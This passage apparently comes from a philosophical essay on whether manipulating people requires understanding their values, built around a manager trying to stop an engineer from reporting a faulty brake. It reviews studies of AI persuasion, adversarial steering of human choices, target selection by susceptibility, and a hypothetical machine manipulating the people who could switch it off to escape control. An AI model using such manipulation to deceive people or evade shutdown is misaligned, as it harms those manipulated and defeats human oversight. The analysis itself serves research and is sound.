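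GPT-5 could thus plan changes in what others believed. In 74 of the 440 tasks involving false beliefs, it succeeded after failing a quiz about the same beliefs, so a system can affect a mind without being able to describe the result. But the characters had no desires, and they always went where the model sent them. Slater and colleagues point out that their results don't show how models would handle desires or intentions, which the manager would need to know about.

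*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o, which is older than o3, for a coherent and consistent model of how mental states cause behavior, whether or not it resembled the human one, and found no such model. All this evidence is compatible with a simple explanation, that models learned to persuade before they learned to plan around another person's mind and have since improved at the planning. If so, the dissociation would be real but specific to one stage of models' development. It would show that a system can influence people without planning theory of mind, but not that the most capable systems lack it.

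### Steering choices with a model of behavior

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) showed in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* that a machine could steer people without any representation of their ends. They wanted a system to learn by trial and error how to push people toward particular choices, but this takes a huge number of attempts, and practicing on people would have been far too slow. So they first collected records of people playing simple games and trained a small neural network to predict each player's next move from the earlier moves, the rewards and whatever was on the screen. The steering system then practiced on this network for hundreds of thousands of steps before they used it on real people.

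In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and sometimes got a smiley face as a reward. Before each choice, the system decided which squares would pay out. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the game, so it couldn't steer players toward one square by giving it more rewards. Instead, it tended to place rewards on the favored square when the player was likely to pick it, and to use up the other square's rewards when the player was likely to miss them. The 157 players chose the favored square 70 percent of the time, rather than the 50 percent one might have expected.

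In another game, people had to press a key when they saw one shape and hold back when they saw a rarer one. The system controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about the individual player. People still made 11.7 mistakes on average over 350 trials, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. In each of the ten rounds of the third game, a trust game, a player could hand over some money, which the experimenters tripled, and the system decided how much to give back. One version was trained to earn as much as possible. It repaid generously at first, returned less once people trusted it, and gave back nothing in the last round. Another version was trained to equalize earnings, and it made the outcome fairer. Both versions were trained on the same model of human players, just as the manager and the safety inspector could use the same table of Nora's values.

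Baker and colleagues' inverse planning infers people's goals from their actions, but the network that Dezfouli and colleagues trained does not represent goals. It has no more than ten internal units and only uses what has happened so far to predict the player's next action.

Even so, the system needed an accurate model of how people choose. The researchers trained another version against a standard learning algorithm instead of the network based on people. When they tested that version on the human-based network, the network chose the favored square only 58 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the version that had trained against it. Feedback alone wasn't enough, because the system needed the network to practice on.

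The games also made it easy to ignore the players' ends. Everyone presumably wanted the smiley faces or the money, and nobody had to decide whether they were worth having. When everyone wants the same thing throughout, a predictor can ignore what they want, much as someone predicting how objects fall on Earth can treat gravity as a constant. Nora, by contrast, wants two conflicting things and may change her mind about how much each should count.

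*Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, has since analyzed the two simpler games with even smaller networks of only four units. It reports that a person's ordinary play, measured before any steering begins, predicts how susceptible they will be to it, with a correlation of −0.60 between the baseline measure and susceptibility. About 36 percent of people resisted. A manipulator could use such a measure to choose targets, though George and colleagues propose using their method to detect manipulation from records of people's behavior.

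### Facts and personal tailoring

Much the same approach works on political opinions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the views of 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared these ratings with those of people who had no such conversation. They also varied the models' instructions, their training and what they knew about the person.

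One of their methods was almost purely influence by feedback. They trained a model on more than 56,000 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. A persuader then drafted at least a dozen replies at every turn and sent the one with the highest prediction. This added 2.3 points to the effect of the openly available models they tested. With this method, a model small enough to run on a laptop did as well as a version of GPT-4o. The gain was only about 0.6 points for models that their developers had already trained heavily.

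Tailoring messages to the person helped much less. In various versions of the experiment, the models received the person's starting opinion, the person's own explanation of it, and facts such as age, gender and party. This added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence added 2.3 points over simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. The two strategies that rely most on what the particular listener cares about both did worse than that basic instruction. They were moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of values the listener already holds, and deep canvassing, which draws people out about their own experiences.

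Conversations with more factual claims were generally more persuasive, and each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The claims didn't have to be true. When the researchers told a version of GPT-4o to focus on information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78 to 62 percent. But falsehood itself didn't seem to help, since a model told to make things up was no more persuasive than one that wasn't.

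This is good evidence that a persuader doesn't need a profile of the individual, but weaker evidence that it doesn't need any grasp of what people value. A fact about a policy persuades someone only if it bears on something they care about. An argument that a new railway will shorten journeys, for example, relies on the listener wanting shorter journeys. Most people do, so checking whether a particular listener does adds little. The models may also have adapted to what people said during the conversation, without a profile. The experiment measured the effect of giving extra information about a person to a model already trained on an enormous amount of text about people in general.

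Giving someone many facts also works better in some situations than in others. In these conversations, the model chose what to bring up, so every claim could support the same conclusion. In the game with three proposals, telling the target everything led them to choose the wrong one. Nora's manager is in a similar position, since most facts about the brake favor reporting it.

### Wary people and single chances

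In all these experiments, the researchers controlled the setting and people did something that mattered little to them. Hackenburg and colleagues say it is unclear whether people outside a survey would sit through long political discussions with a machine. Their typical effect was around 9 points on a 100-point scale. Agreeing somewhat more with a statement about housing policy is a much smaller thing than deciding to let strangers ride in a dangerous lift.

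The manager also gets only one chance with Nora. A system that steers people toward a square can recover from a bad move on the next trial, but if the manager sends Nora a friendly note and she calls the regulator, he learns of his mistake too late to stop her. He can learn from other engineers' cases, but only to the extent that they resemble hers.

People also talk to each other. Suppose three engineers discover over lunch that each of them got a warm note from the same director in the week after finding a fault. The notes will stop working, and may make all three readier to report. The manager could not have predicted this from his records, because they come from people who suspected nothing. Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge the general problem that a model of behavior may predict badly once steering pushes people into situations its data didn't cover. To foresee what the engineers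 will do after that lunch, the manager would need to know something about their ends, such as that they hate being manipulated or that they feel responsible for one another.

There is some evidence for this objection, since suspicion does change how people behave. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes experiments with five games in which people trusted and cooperated less when they knew that an AI was making the other player's decisions. Participants in the persuasion game didn't know whether they were dealing with a person or o3. The program in that game is also the closest thing in these studies to a careful listener, because only relevant facts could persuade it, and o3 hardly ever persuaded it without seeing its values. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may be better than o3 at persuading targets who examine a message closely,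 but they haven't tested this.

The program, however, accepted every claim as true and revealed its exact preferences to anyone who asked. None of these studies tested influence on people who had been warned, could consult each other, and had weeks to think. There is also no good evidence yet that a richer model of the listener would help to influence such people. *Think Thrice Before You Speak (2026)* describes a persuasive system that reasons explicitly about the other person's mental states, but only six volunteers took part in its live conversations.

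### Scale and repetition

Defenders of the view can reply that a system that talks to millions of people can do badly with most of them and still have a large effect. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that about six minutes with a chatbot that favored Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her. That is a small change in one voter's attitude, but it would be valuable to a campaign that could produce it across a whole electorate. If ordinary behavior also reveals who is easily steered, as George and colleagues found in their simple games, the system could focus on those people.

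Repetition might also make up for shallow understanding. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36 and 42 percent of the change in opinion produced by a conversation with GPT-4o remained one month later. A system that spoke to the same people every week might build on what remained. But this is a guess, since nobody in the study had a long series of conversations on one issue. Each conversation could just as well have less effect than the last as people tired of the arguments, and the researchers note that, under some theories of communication, there is a hard limit on how far anyone can be persuaded.

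The point about single chances is also weaker for a machine that deals with many people. Nora makes her decision once, but a machine that dealt with thousands of firms would see thousands of engineers in roughly her position, including some who grew suspicious and compared notes. It could learn from them how to handle suspicion. How well this worked would depend on how closely the next case resembled the earlier ones, and none of these experiments tested that for choices people cared about deeply.

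How much shallow influence can achieve therefore depends on how many failures the manipulator can tolerate. Someone trying to win an election can ignore the voters who see through him, but the manager has to persuade Nora, because a single report would expose the brake. A machine trying to escape human control would be in the manager's position if any one of a dozen people could switch it off. It would have to influence each of those people, probably in circumstances that none of them had faced before. A record of what worked on others would help only if it showed what these people would care about in the new case.

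## Whether an outsider can predict values in new cases

Nora's colleagues call one engineer disloyal for complaining about a teammate to head office, and another for writing a friend a lukewarm reference, but not a third who told a friend to his face that his work was careless. Suppose the manager has a long list of such cases, with a neutral description of what each person did, but doesn't understand why anybody minds disloyalty. He wants to know whether Nora would think it disloyal to send the regulator a report that described the fault but named nobody, which no one at the firm has ever done.

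John McDowell argued in 1981 that a list of someone's past value judgments might not help an outsider predict their judgments in new cases. If he was right, a detached model of Nora's values could record all her past judgments correctly and still fail to predict her next one in a new case.

### McDowell's outsider

Philosophers call "disloyal," "cruel" and "courageous" thick concepts because each both describes and evaluates an act. People who call an act cruel normally condemn it, but not every bad act is cruel. Thin concepts such as "wrong" evaluate an act but barely describe it.

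McDowell was arguing against non-cognitivism, the view that value judgments express attitudes such as approval, not beliefs. R. M. Hare and some other non-cognitivists had divided each thick concept, such as cruelty, into a neutral description and an attitude toward whatever fits it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts*, McDowell replied that if "cruel" could be divided like this, someone could learn the description alone and then pick out exactly the acts that other people call cruel, without understanding what they have against cruelty. He thought nobody could do that in new cases, so "cruel" can't be divided.

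Nora's manager can ignore the conclusion, which is about the meaning of moral words, but the claim about new cases matters to him. McDowell supported that claim by imagining an outsider who hasn't tried to make sense of a close-knit community's admiration for some virtue. The acts the community admires may have nothing in common that the outsider could describe in neutral terms, an idea philosophers call shapelessness. If so, the outsider would have no basis for predicting whether the community would admire a new act.

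Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, gives the example of an elderly man who puts on colorful clothes and dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer may see this as an act of filial piety. A foreigner could watch the dance several times and notice everything the performances had in common without knowing why it counts as piety. Watching would not help him recognize a quite different act that the Chinese observer would also call pious.

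Hare thought an outsider could make such predictions. He imagined a hard-bitten person who doesn't value kindness but has learned which qualities other people call kind. If this person meets someone whose qualities are slightly different but "very like them," he can predict that others will call her kind too. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, objects that Hare assumes the likeness is visible from outside, which McDowell denied. For example, a report to the regulator looks very like a complaint to head office, but whether the two are alike in the way that matters depends on what is wrong with disloyalty. Blomberg also thinks, however, that McDowell's argument rests on a contestable intuition about the outsider, and that nobody has shown it to be correct.

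Even if the intuition is correct, it does not show that predicting a community's judgments requires sharing its admiration. McDowell's outsider fails because he makes no attempt to understand that admiration, and McDowell saw no difficulty in predicting people's judgments without sharing it. In this respect the argument is weaker than his 1978 argument about sharing a virtuous person's view.

### The ethnographer

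In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), the philosopher Bernard Williams held that an insightful observer, such as an ethnographer, is better placed than the outsider. She can learn to anticipate how people will use a thick concept without holding the values behind it, but Williams thought that she must "grasp imaginatively its evaluative point." For example, an atheist who lives among believers may learn to tell which jokes they would find blasphemous, including new ones. She does this by taking up their concern for what is sacred while she considers the joke, though she may still find it funny herself.

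The outsider has to weigh things as the believers would, at least in her imagination, but she can do this without adopting their values or letting them change what she does. If Williams is right, then, predicting values in new cases requires the capacity to evaluate but doesn't require being moved by those values.

Blomberg complains that it isn't clear what grasping the point of a value amounts to. It can't be accepting the value, since the ethnographer doesn't, and it can't be knowing a neutral description of the cases, since there may be none. According to simulation theory, she grasps the point by evaluating the joke offline. That would explain how human observers do it, because they can already evaluate things, but a machine without that ability would need another method.

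### Learning from a limited number of examples

The philosophers Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith thought there must be a pattern for an outsider to find. Their argument, in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), starts from the fact that people learn a concept from a limited number of examples and can then apply it to new cases. As Tsu explains it, they hold that people can do this only because the examples have something in common, which learners pick up even if they can't put it into words.

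The feature the examples share may be complicated. Wittgenstein pointed out that tennis, baseball and board games share no single feature that makes them all games, only a network of overlapping similarities. Jackson and his colleagues answer that the games still share a disjunctive feature, that of having F1 or F2 or F3. If the acts that people call cruel share such a feature, and one can state it in neutral terms, then anything able to detect it could apply the concept to new cases. It would need only correct information about what people value.

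Tsu collects several objections. Jay Garfield argues that people couldn't learn an enormously complex pattern, and that if the pattern were short and clear, somebody would already have written it down. This may be a good objection to an account of how people learn, but a machine might learn a pattern too long for anybody to state. Others question whether people pick up a common feature at all. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people identify a robin as a bird faster than they identify a penguin as one, which suggests that they learn from typical examples. John Horty thinks that competence is knowing rules of thumb, such as that birds fly, and knowing when those rules fail. Neither proposal rules out an outsider predicting new cases, since a machine can also learn typical examples and exceptions.

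Tsu draws an objection from McDowell that is harder to answer. The acts that people call disloyal may share no pattern except that people with certain concerns respond to them in the same way. The manager would then have to study the people instead of the acts. He could still do this from outside, since whatever produces their responses is also finite. But a model that responded to new acts as these people do would contain something very much like their sense of what matters.

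Even where there is a pattern, a learner may pick the wrong one. The manager's list fits equally well whether disloyalty means criticizing a colleague behind his back or damaging the career of somebody who relied on you. A report that described the fault and named nobody would be disloyal only on the second reading. Someone who shared Nora's concerns might settle on one reading without noticing the other. So the argument from limited examples shows at most that there is a pattern to learn, and a learner may also need a feeling for which similarities count. People get this feeling from growing up among others who have it, and a machine might get it from training.

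The pattern could be intricate, because whether a fact counts as a reason may depend on other facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark. Its being funny is usually a reason to make it, and a better reason if everybody is unduly gloomy, but perhaps no reason at all if the remark would also be offensive. Similarly, the fact that Nora's colleague covered for her could give her a reason to protect him, unless he did it only so that she would owe him something. Some philosophers argue that people could judge new cases reliably only if there were a finite number of such factors and they interacted in regular ways. That regularity would also help a machine learn them. Others reply that people gain knowledge in many other areas without relying on principles.

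Most people on both sides accept that two acts can't differ morally without differing in some other way. In theory, then, a table could pair every neutral description of an act with the correct moral verdict. But nobody has this table, and a record of past cases fills in only a few rows.

Jonathan Dancy, who thinks that morality doesn't depend on principles, has suggested that artificial neural networks show how a creature could master a concept whose cases have nothing else in common. *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* describes simple networks that classify moral cases, but raises doubts about whether they support Dancy's view. The manager can use a network trained on examples if it classifies new cases as Nora would, whether or not those cases have anything else in common.

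### Centaur

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a network can learn to predict human choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made 10,681,650 choices, and wrote out each person's session as text. In some experiments people chose repeatedly between options with uncertain rewards, and in others they memorized things or learned to sort objects into categories. The researchers then trained a small set of parameters added to Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, to predict what each person would do next. They called the model Centaur.

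For each choice, they recorded the probability that Centaur had given to what the person did, and did the same for the original Llama and for models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks. The table gives the typical probability as a geometric mean, calculated from their average scores, so confident mistakes lower it a great deal. Higher is better, but the rows aren't comparable because the tasks allow different numbers of answers.

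| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| New story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| New structure | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| New domain | 19% | 15% | none |

For the new story, the researchers took a game from Centaur's training data, in which players search for treasure by spaceship, and replaced the spaceships with magic carpets. For the new structure, they added a third option to a game with two. The new domain was logical reasoning, with questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues also report that Centaur predicted people's behavior well in six other kinds of experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

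This is impressive, but most of these tests changed people's circumstances without changing their ends. For example, a player who travels by carpet still wants the treasure. The experiment on moral decisions comes closer to what McDowell had in mind, but a good average score doesn't show how Centaur would handle a case that depended on an unfamiliar consideration.

Critics have asked whether Centaur attends to the task at all. According to Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, two groups found that it kept most of its accuracy when they removed the task instructions or left it with little more than a list of the person's earlier choices. Each group had looked at only four experiments. Oh and Gobet trained fourteen smaller models on the same data, and studied eight of them on 27 experiments, removing one kind of information after another. They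 measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − L_reduced) / (ln k − L_full)

k is the number of possible answers, L is the model's average error score with the reduced or the full text, and ln k is the score from guessing at random. R is 1 if the model does as well with the reduced text as with the full text, and 0 if it does no better than chance with the reduced text.

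Without the instructions, R was still 0.84. When Oh and Gobet also replaced what people saw and the feedback they got with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points," R fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only the history of choices, it was −0.26. These models therefore use what happened in the experiment, and don't seem to merely continue a sequence of button presses.

The result for the instructions is odd, however, because the instructions tell people their goal. A model that does nearly as well without them seems not to need information about the goal, but perhaps it infers the goal from the feedback. Anyone who reads that a player pressed a button and won points can guess what the player wants. Nora's goal would be much harder to guess from her behavior, because she isn't awarded points for it.

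Oh and Gobet's models did worse on unfamiliar experiments. On eighteen experiments from a newer collection, only three of the fourteen models beat the best model that had received no training on psychology experiments. Larger models did clearly better there, although size had made little difference on familiar experiments, where a model with 0.6 billion parameters could match one with 70 billion. Skill in new cases may come mostly from what large models learn from ordinary text, with records of choices adding little.

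Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, ran a test closer to McDowell's question. They slightly reworded moral scenarios in ways that greatly changed their meaning, then compared people's judgments with those of several language models, including Centaur. The models' judgments differed noticeably from people's, and the models also differed greatly from one another on new items. An outsider who had learned only what disloyal acts look like would make mistakes of this kind. But Centaur is built on a language model from 2024, and models have become far more capable since, so its mistakes are weak evidence about what a machine could learn.

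A language model's success at predicting values in new cases wouldn't refute McDowell either. His outsider hasn't tried to understand what people admire, whereas a language model has learned from text in which people call things cruel, explain why, and argue with anyone who disagrees. It may have learned the point of the concept of cruelty as well as which cases it covers. If so, it is more like Williams's ethnographer than like the manager with his list.

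### Simulated survey respondents

Centaur predicts what participants in an experiment will do, and its only information about them is what they have done so far. Park and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, instead had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The model's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and behavior, matched the person's own about 69 percent of the time. When the same people retook the survey two weeks later, they matched their own earlier answers about 81 percent of the time. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the 85 percent that Park and colleagues reported.

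Simulated respondents given only the person's basic demographic details did considerably worse, at about 71 percent, so the interviews supplied something about the individual that membership of a group did not. But most questions in such a survey are about things people already have views on, and a two-hour conversation about someone's life will reveal or suggest many of those views. It is less clear how much the conversation would reveal about what the person would do if two of those views conflicted for the first time.

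Researchers have since trained models directly on large social surveys and on people's social media posts. Oh and Gobet point out that the data behind Centaur don't follow the same person from one experiment to another. Neither does the successor dataset, Psych-201, which is three and a half times as large. A model trained on either can learn how people usually behave in a task and adjust to what a participant has done in it so far, but it can't learn how someone's caution with money relates to how she treats her friends. The manager would need that kind of knowledge to predict, from Nora's past conduct, a choice unlike any she has made before.

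### Whether such systems simulate or theorize

Researchers often say that language models "simulate" people, but they don't agree on what this means. Simmons (2025), in *Heads or Tails*, proposes a definition and applies it to a coin toss. An observer thinks of a fair coin as landing heads half the time. She asks a language model to flip a coin, and takes the answer "Heads" to stand for the coin's landing heads. The model simulates the coin for her if the outcomes she reads off from its answers have the same probabilities as the outcomes in her own picture of the coin:

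M_O(Pr_O) = τ(M_L(Pr_L))

The left side is the distribution of outcomes the observer expects, and the right side is the distribution of the model's outputs after τ translates them into heads and tails. A model that answers "Heads" 51 percent of the time fails this test, but passes one that allows small differences.

On this definition, whether something simulates Nora depends on how the person asking thinks of her. If the manager thinks of her only as somebody who reports faults 77 percent of the time, a biased coin simulates her. If he also considers how she responds to news, the coin no longer simulates her, but a table with her weights for loyalty and safety may. Neither the coin nor the table makes decisions, so the definition requires resemblance but not the reuse of a decision-making mechanism. We therefore can't use it to tell whether a machine predicts Nora by deciding as she would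 or by applying a theory of her.

One possible test is to have the model generate choices on its own. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) distinguish between predicting a person's next choice, given all the earlier ones, and producing a whole series of choices that looks human. They had Centaur play a game in which one option paid off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, with the odds swapping after 50 rounds. People usually notice the change within several rounds and switch. Centaur shifted only weakly toward the better option, and in some runs it kept choosing the old one to the end. The original Llama switched more naturally, although it was worse at predicting choices.

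In another game, people explore more when they have several choices left in which to use what they learn. Binz and colleagues reported that Centaur, playing on its own, explored about as much as people did and earned a similar reward. Namazova and colleagues looked at how often Centaur chose the better option, and found that the number of choices left didn't affect this the way it does in people. The two groups measured different things, so both may be right.

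Centaur's failures suggest that it doesn't contain a working copy of a human decision-maker. They don't prove it, because Centaur could be simulating one poorly, and small errors can build up when a system learns from its own choices. Success wouldn't have proved much either, since a system could also produce a human-looking series of choices by using a good enough theory of how people play the game.

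Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on a study in which participants predicted the moves of either other people or an artificial agent in four economic games. Like the human participants, Centaur predicted people's moves much more accurately (64 percent correct) than the agent's (35 percent). This difference would appear if Centaur predicted others by using its own human-like tendencies. It would also appear if Centaur had learned a theory of human beings from human data, since such a theory would not be expected to cover machines.

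A more informative test would be to change how the machine makes its own decisions and see whether its predictions about other people change too. Suppose engineers train a model to give less weight to loyalty in its own decisions, without giving it any new information about Nora. If it then predicts less loyalty from her, it is probably using its own decision-making to predict her. If its predictions stay the same, it probably has a separate model of her. Engineers can do this because they often retrain models, but nobody can do it to a person on purpose. Oh and Gobet cite a 2026 study by Binz and others, which found that post-training, the later stage in which developers shape how a model behaves, makes language models behave less like people. This result would be expected if models predicted people partly from their own tendencies, but the retraining may instead have damaged the models'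 information about people.

Some psychologists would say that none of this makes Centaur a model of the mind. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, sees it as a step toward a "unified model of behavior sans cognition," and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether good predictions show that Centaur works as people do. Oh and Gobet accept that models like theirs explain nothing about how people arrive at a choice. That explanation matters a great deal for psychology, but the manager would need only predictions that held up in Nora's case.

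### When Nora rethinks what she cares about

A table of Nora's weights is no longer enough to predict her judgment once she starts to reconsider them. Suppose she lies awake thinking about the year her colleague covered for her, and remembers that he did it by signing for tests she hadn't finished. She had always thought of that as loyalty. Now it looks to her like the same habit that let the faulty brake through, and by morning she no longer thinks reporting the fault would be disloyal.

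The manager's list would now mislead him, because Nora has stopped using the word as she did when he compiled it. Williams thought that people who stand back from a practice and ask whether it is the right way to go on tend to lose or replace the thick concepts that belonged to it. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that they may also keep a concept and value it differently. Nora could still call silence loyal but decide that loyalty matters less than she thought. Either change would lead her to report the brake, but they might lead her to different choices the next time a friend asked her for a reference.

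To predict this, the manager would have to know about the unfinished tests and realize that Nora would probably think of them. He would have to recognize that the tests bear on loyalty, although nothing on his list connects the two. He would also have to judge whether she would see the thought as a discovery or a convenient excuse, and whether she would stop there or go on to remember how much her colleague had risked for her.

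Knowing how other engineers' views tend to shift wouldn't tell him which thought will persuade Nora, and he needs to know that if he wants to keep it from occurring to her. A machine might do better by listing the thoughts she could have and estimating how convincing she would find each one. Its method has to give the same results as weighing the reasons would, even for considerations absent from its training, whether we call that method weighing reasons or applying an excellent theory of how Nora weighs them.

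None of the tests of Centaur or of the simulated respondents shows whether a machine can do this. The closest is the game in which the two options swap payoffs, but what the player wants stays the same throughout. That game also shows how a good average can hide the most important failure. Suppose an engineer keeps quiet about ten faults, then changes her mind and reports the next ten. A forecaster who always predicts that she will do what she did last time is wrong in only one of his nineteen predictions, but that is the one about her first report.

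The 85 percent figure for simulated respondents has a similar weakness. It is adjusted because people don't always give the same answer twice. Some presumably ticked a different box by accident or hesitated between two answers, but others may have thought about the question in the meantime and changed their minds. The adjustment treats both groups as equally unreliable. To test whether a machine can predict changes of mind, researchers would have to separate the two groups and check whether the machine could identify in advance who would reconsider and why.

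A group's total is easier to predict than one person's choice. Suppose 1,000 engineers are in Nora's position and each has a 0.77 probability of reporting the fault, independently of the others. The expected number of reports is 770, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.77 × 0.23), or about 13. About 95 percent of the time, the number will be between 744 and 796. If we use the same model to predict that Nora herself will report, the chance of being wrong is about 23 percent.

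A forecast can be right about a group and still be no use for predicting what its members will do. There would also be 770 reports if 770 of the engineers were certain to report and the other 230 were certain not to. The manager would then want to know which kind Nora was, and he couldn't learn that from the total. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur, playing on its own, reproduced the mixture of learning strategies in a human population, including people who relied entirely on one strategy or the other. This helps predict how a population will behave, but it doesn't identify any particular person's strategy.

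The group also becomes harder to predict if its members change their minds together. Suppose one argument, such as the one about the unfinished tests, halves the weight that every engineer gives to loyalty. With the weights and choice rule used earlier for Nora, the probability of a report rises from 0.77 to 0.92, and the expected number of reports rises from 770 to about 920. The original forecast of 770 would be too low by more than ten standard deviations. Individual quirks cancel out in a large group, but an argument that convinces one engineer may also convince the others, and they can share it with each other.

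## What people who lack a feeling can still read in others

Stich and Nichols proposed testing whether people who can no longer make certain decisions also become unable to predict them. The same test works for feelings. If simulation theory is right, a manager who had never felt guilt would have no experience to help him imagine how guilty Nora would feel about naming her colleague, and he might badly misjudge what she would do to avoid that guilt.

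Researchers have mostly studied simpler feelings than guilt, such as fear, disgust and pain. Some of the people they tested had lost one of these feelings through illness or injury, and others had never had it.

### Losing a feeling and misreading it

Alvin Goldman and Chandra Sripada argued in 2005 that people who lose the capacity for an emotion also become bad at recognizing it in faces, and they discussed such paired deficits for fear, disgust and anger. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they took the pairs as evidence that we recognize an emotion by simulating it in ourselves, so someone who can't produce the emotion can't recognize it either. A theory-theorist, who thinks we recognize emotions by using knowledge about them, has to suppose that the damage also happened to destroy the patient's knowledge of that one emotion but not of the others. That is possible, but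 theory-theory gives no reason to expect it.

The evidence about fear does not clearly support this argument. The best-known patient, S.M., has damage on both sides of the brain to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear. She has trouble recognizing fear in faces and seems to feel little of it herself. But researchers at Caltech found that amygdala damage impairs the use of information from people's eyes, which are very important for recognizing fear. When they told S.M. to look at the eyes, she recognized fear normally. She may therefore have had trouble with faces because of where she looked, not because she had lost the feeling.

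Other patients don't fit the pattern well either. According to *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions*, half of the reported patients with amygdala damage recognize fear normally, and S.M. shows a normal range of emotion in company. In *Unimpaired discrimination of fearful prosody after amygdala lesion*, two patients listened to voices. One distinguished fearful from neutral speech as well as healthy people did, and the other did better than healthy people.

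Cardinale, Reber and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral amygdala damage linked to impaired ability to predict others' fear*, asked patients with this damage to predict people's emotions from written scenarios. The patients were worse than other people at predicting fear but not at predicting other emotions. The test included no faces or voices, so where the patients looked on a face can't explain this result. Cardinale and colleagues think these patients have an impaired concept of fear, and that people understand fear in others partly by representing it in themselves.

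The same patients made normal judgments about whether it was permissible to frighten someone. A manager with the same damage might know that he shouldn't threaten Nora and still fail to foresee that a threat would frighten her. A detached model would instead predict her fear but have no view about whether causing it was wrong. But damage this specific is very rare, so a study can include only a handful of people. The conflict between the findings on faces, voices and scenarios may therefore take a long time to resolve.

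### Two routes to disgust

In a brain-imaging study by Bruno Wicker and colleagues, people watched videos of disgusted faces and then inhaled foul smells. One region, the left anterior insula, responded particularly strongly to both. Goldman concluded that seeing a disgusted face produces a faint disgust in the observer. He calls this mirroring. Unlike imagining oneself in the other person's position, it is automatic and usually unconscious.

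Goldman argued that people recognize disgust in others by faintly feeling it themselves, and he cited two patients with damage to the insula, NK and B. Science News' *Man's brain incurs disgusting loss* reports that NK, a stroke patient, took the same tests as 20 adults without brain damage and made frequent mistakes only on disgusted faces. However, Barlassina (2012), in *Simulation is not enough*, points out that there is little evidence that either man had stopped feeling disgust. The researchers who studied B relied on their everyday dealings with him. NK filled in a questionnaire, which is a better test of what someone knows about disgust than of what he feels.

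Barlassina finds better evidence in Huntington's disease, an inherited disorder that gradually damages the brain. In one study, people with the disease reacted abnormally to vomit-like smells and to ketchup mixed with yogurt, although their general sense of smell and their ratings of pleasant smells and tastes were normal. Several studies have found that people with the disease are bad at recognizing disgusted faces, in some cases before other symptoms appear. Among people who carried the gene but had no symptoms yet, those whose insula had shrunk most had the most trouble recognizing disgust.

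So far this is another paired deficit, but Hillel Aviezer and colleagues also showed 21 people in the early stages of the disease a picture of a man holding dirty underwear, with his head cut out of the image. The participants chose which of six words (happiness, sadness, surprise, disgust, anger or fear) best described what he felt. They had done very badly when choosing among the same words for disgusted faces, but they did as well as healthy people with the headless man.

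Barlassina concludes that there are at least two ways to recognize disgust, since Huntington's disease should otherwise have affected both tasks. In the first, seeing a disgusted face makes the observer feel a little disgust, which the observer then attributes to the other person. In the second, the observer only needs to know that dirty underwear disgusts people to infer what the man feels. Huntington's disease damages the first route and leaves the second largely intact.

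A simulation theorist might answer that the participants deliberately imagined being disgusted. Barlassina replies that, on Goldman's account, imagining disgust means producing something like it in oneself, which the participants would presumably find hard. They might instead have copied the man's posture and recognized the emotion from that. But disgust has no posture of its own, and the man would just look careful if he were holding a pencil in the same way.

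The inference that there are two routes seems sound, but I would not rely much on the claim that the second works without any feeling.

The disease weakens disgust but doesn't necessarily abolish it, and a faint reaction might be enough to choose between six words when the picture is as plain as this one. The participants had also felt disgust normally for most of their lives, so they may have learned what disgusts people from their own reactions.

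Their knowledge also had gaps. In another study, people with the disease had trouble thinking of disgusting situations and tended to describe immoral acts instead. They could still sort words such as "maggot" into the right category, and all of them classified a picture of a cockroach on leftover pizza as disgusting. But when they saw injuries and mutilations, which healthy people called disgusting, they tended to choose sadness or fear, which are also reasonable responses to an injury. Someone who works from a list of disgusting things may classify a cockroach correctly but still misjudge situations that could provoke several feelings, as in Nora's case.

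### People who have never felt pain

A few people are born with a nerve disorder that prevents them from feeling pain anywhere in the body, so they can't rely on memories of pain when they judge how much something hurts others. Nicolas Danziger and two colleagues tested twelve of them in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006). None winced or pulled away when the researchers pricked them, pinched them or touched them with something at 50°C.

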